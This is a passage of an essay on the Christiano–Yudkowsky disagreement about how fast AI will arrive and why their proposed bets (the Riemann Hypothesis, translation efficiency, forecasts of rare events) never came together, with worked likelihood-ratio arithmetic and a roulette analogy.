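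Cotra explained the difference using the Wright brothers' first flight, at Kitty Hawk in 1903. Christiano expects smooth progress on measures that many people are working to improve, such as the cost of travelling a mile, which the flight did not change. The flight was a big jump in how high a machine could fly, which almost nobody was trying to improve. She said it corresponds to the arrival of AGI on Yudkowsky's view, and on Christiano's to something like AlexNet, the image-recognition network that started the deep learning boom in 2012. Yudkowsky would not have cared about a bet on the cost per mile, nor Christiano about one on height.

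### The Riemann Hypothesis

Yudkowsky looked for an event that had little to do with the economy and suggested a machine proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, an unsolved conjecture about prime numbers. Christiano gave a one-in-three chance that such a proof would come before sustained world economic growth of 7% a year. He guessed that Yudkowsky would say more than 90%.

Those numbers would have made this a good bet, because a proof coming first would have favoured Yudkowsky by 90/33, or 2.7 to one, and growth coming first would have favoured Christiano by 67/10, or 6.7 to one. But Yudkowsky said he was confident only that the growth would not come before the end of the world. He put the chance of a proof before the end at about 65% if there was plenty of time left and 40% if there were only about five years. He also worried that growth might reach 7% for reasons unrelated to AI, and wanted somebody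 else's estimate of that risk before he bet at 80%.

The two men had given probabilities for different events. The question had three possible outcomes: the proof comes first, the growth comes first, or the world ends before either. Yudkowsky put much of his probability on the last, in which case nobody could collect on a bet. The next day, Christiano said that a proof would not surprise him much anyway, and they dropped the subject. Neither the proof nor the growth has happened yet.

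### Signs before the end

The growth bet had the same problem, since Yudkowsky could win it only when the world was about to end. He pointed out that the problem was general. He had named events that would make him concede ground to Christiano, starting with $50 billion invested in a single model, but these gave only Christiano ways to win. He thought Christiano should now give him, in return, a list of events that would make Christiano worry that Yudkowsky's picture of the world was right.

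Christiano named several:

- AI that could run factories that build more factories, with little economic effect because nobody deploys it
- AI that can fully replace programmers, while investment in improving it is still small
- a demonstration by DeepMind that creates perhaps ten times as much value as the company spends on research
- a method that stops improving with size until a clever idea makes it work

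All of these could happen while people were still around to settle a bet. Companies now invest hundreds of billions of dollars a year, so it's hard to see how the prediction about programmers could still come true.

The possible bet they took furthest was about how much a single clever idea could help. Christiano said he would be surprised if one helped more than quadrupling spending on computing power, and that smaller gains would surprise him as the field grew. Yudkowsky asked whether the transformer would have exceeded this threshold when it was new. Christiano checked the original paper and found that the transformer matched earlier translation programs with about a tenth of the computing power for English to French, and about a hundredth for English to German. He counted this as evidence against his own view but did not expect such large gains again. He said that DeepMind beating Google's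 other AI laboratory by a factor of ten on translation the next year would be "a significant strike against Paul".

Yudkowsky was encouraged, and they tried out the terms on an imaginary DeepMind translation program released in 2023. They needed to settle which earlier program to compare it with, whether a year-old one would do, whether DeepMind had simply spent more, and whether enough people had worked on translation for a jump to be surprising. Yudkowsky doubted that companies would publish the figures for expensive models. He was right about OpenAI, which in 2023 did not disclose how much computing power it had used for GPT-4.

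He did not give a probability for the tenfold saving, though. He said his view allowed for such announcements more than Christiano's did but did not require them. After they had discussed the subject for an afternoon, Christiano wrote that they should follow up later, and signed off.

Writing the terms of a bet was a real obstacle. The Olympiad terms still needed clarifying three and a half years later, even though the contest published its marks. But people could get past this. Cotra had offered to help with the benchmarks, and Barnett and Besiroglu wrote the whole list themselves and let anyone accept it.

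### How slowly small disagreements decide

In November, while Christiano and Yudkowsky were settling on their Olympiad probabilities, Christiano considered what several such forecasts could show. He imagined eight events, each of which he gave a 4% chance and Yudkowsky gave a 12% chance.

If none of the eight events happens, the likelihood ratio is (0.96/0.88)⁸, about 2.0 in Christiano's favour. If exactly one happens, the ratio is (0.12/0.04) × (0.88/0.96)⁷, about 1.6 in his opponent's favour, close to Christiano's estimate of 1.5. The table gives the chance of each result if the events are independent.

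| Events that happen | Chance if 4% is right | Chance if 12% is right | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 36% | 2.0 to one for Christiano |
| One | 24% | 39% | 1.6 to one for his opponent |
| Two or more | 4% | 25% | 6.5 to one for his opponent |

Even if the opponent is exactly right, there is a 36% chance that none of the events happen and he loses ground. Christiano has a 28% chance of losing ground even if he is right.

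A neutral reader would need 3.32 bits of evidence to reach odds of ten to one. Each event that fails to happen adds about 0.126 bits in Christiano's favor, and each one that happens subtracts 1.585. If 4% is the right probability, he gains 0.057 bits per bet on average and needs about 58 bets. If 12% is right, his opponent gains 0.08 bits per bet on average and needs about 42. If they settled eight bets a year, this would take more than seven years in the first case and more than five in the second. It would take longer still if the events were connected, as they would be if the same few companies were responsible for most of them.

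Larger disagreements take far fewer bets to settle. If one man said 75% and the other 25%, about four bets would be enough, but Yudkowsky had said it would be very hard to find events within five years on which they differed that much.

A list of predictions from Christiano could have allowed a quick test despite Yudkowsky's wide range of expectations, but Christiano never wrote one. Suppose he had written down 20 predictions and given each 90%, and Yudkowsky, expecting a less orderly future, had given each 70%. If 18 came true, as Christiano would expect, the result would favour Christiano by about ten to one. If 14 came true, as Yudkowsky would expect, it would favour Yudkowsky by about 22 to one. One such list could provide as much evidence as dozens of bets on rare events, again assuming the predictions were independent.

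### Predicting the endpoint without the path

The defender who answered Turner had argued that Yudkowsky claims to know where AI is heading, not how it will get there. A gambler can be in this position if she starts with £100 and bets £1 at a time on red at roulette until she has either doubled her money or lost it all. Red covers 18 of the wheel's 37 numbers, so each spin is close to a coin toss, and nobody can say with any confidence whether she will be ahead after ten spins. But she will almost certainly lose everything, because her chance of doubling her money is 1/(1 + (19/18)¹⁰⁰), or less than half a percent.

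The casino can be this confident only because it knows the odds. If red covered 19 numbers instead of 18, by the same formula she would almost certainly double her money. An observer who saw only the results would need about 1,600 spins, on average, to reach ten-to-one odds on whether red covered 18 numbers or 19. So a confident forecast of the endpoint can be correct even when the next few steps give almost no evidence about it, but a small mistake about the mechanism can reverse the forecast.

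The biologist Paul Ehrlich made such a mistake. In *The Population Bomb* (1968), he predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s, whatever anyone did. The outcome depended on details that seemed irrelevant to his reasoning, which was that population was growing exponentially and the supply of farmland was limited. Farmers adopted new varieties of wheat and rice, and parents had fewer children. World population has more than doubled since then, and famines have killed a much smaller share of it.

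Yudkowsky thinks AI is more like the roulette wheel. In his commentary on Christiano's essay, he granted more than once that AI might bring economic gains first, each time adding that everyone still dies. He may be right that many paths lead to that outcome, but outsiders could not inspect the mechanism he thought was responsible, which is why Ngo wanted to see a prediction derived from it.

The defence also covers only predictions about the endpoint, such as whether AI kills everyone. How suddenly AI becomes powerful is part of the path, and Yudkowsky made a very confident prediction about the path when he said that no four-year doubling of output would come before the end.

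Anyone who relies on this defence cannot claim near-term events as evidence for their theory, because the theory does not imply which of those events are likely. Yet in the same commentary Yudkowsky wrote that AlphaGo, GPT-3 and AlphaFold 2 had refuted Hanson's expectations. He also wrote that the "sharp jagged rapidly-generalizing things that happened along the way to the world's end" would keep proving believers in slow takeoff wrong. AlphaGo could be evidence for his view over Christiano's only if he thought jagged events were more likely than Christiano did, and in that case he could have bet on them.

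### What a refusal to bet shows

Some readers concluded from the lack of bets that Yudkowsky's view had no content. In *Truth and Probability* (1926), the philosopher Frank Ramsey proposed measuring belief by the odds a person will accept, but warned that the method is inexact. How much people value money depends on how much they already have, and some are especially eager or reluctant to bet. An offer to bet can also be a sign that the other person knows more. Christiano had tried to remove this worry by letting Yudkowsky choose the subject. Even so, Yudkowsky would not promise to take the other forecasters' side against Christiano, because he thought Christiano knew something about the field.

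Yudkowsky also held back because he thought it was too early to bet when neither of them could say where their disagreement began. He preferred to start from their pictures of the end and work backwards. He did seem open to some tests, since he wondered about putting his $6,000 retirement account into investments that Christiano or Shulman chose, to see whether their way of thinking produced amazing results.

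The charge that Yudkowsky's view was empty is wrong, because the view was not compatible with every outcome. He ruled out the four-year doubling and the harmless AI-made strawberries, and he gave a higher probability than Christiano to an Olympiad gold, which happened. He also said that nobody would reach AGI just by adding layers to existing networks, and he expected it to take at least one more big insight, perhaps two to four.

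But most of these forecasts could not help anyone choose between the two men within a few years. Christiano didn't expect the strawberries soon either, and said he didn't think he disagreed about the layers. They never defined a "big insight", so people could reasonably disagree about whether the reasoning models that OpenAI released from 2024, which combined the transformer with new training methods, count as one.

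Yudkowsky's reluctance to bet did more to weaken his narrower claim about whose forecasts had been better, which was that reality keeps surprising people like Christiano. Christiano said frustration with this claim was a large part of why he had wanted to bet.

Other people have had similar trouble finding a near-term test, even with more time and help. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger, Morris and colleagues (2024) brought together 22 forecasters and experts who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The worried group put the chance at 20% and the sceptical group at 0.12%. They looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and would change their minds the most. They expected the answer to one of the best questions to narrow the gap of about 20 percentage points by about one point.
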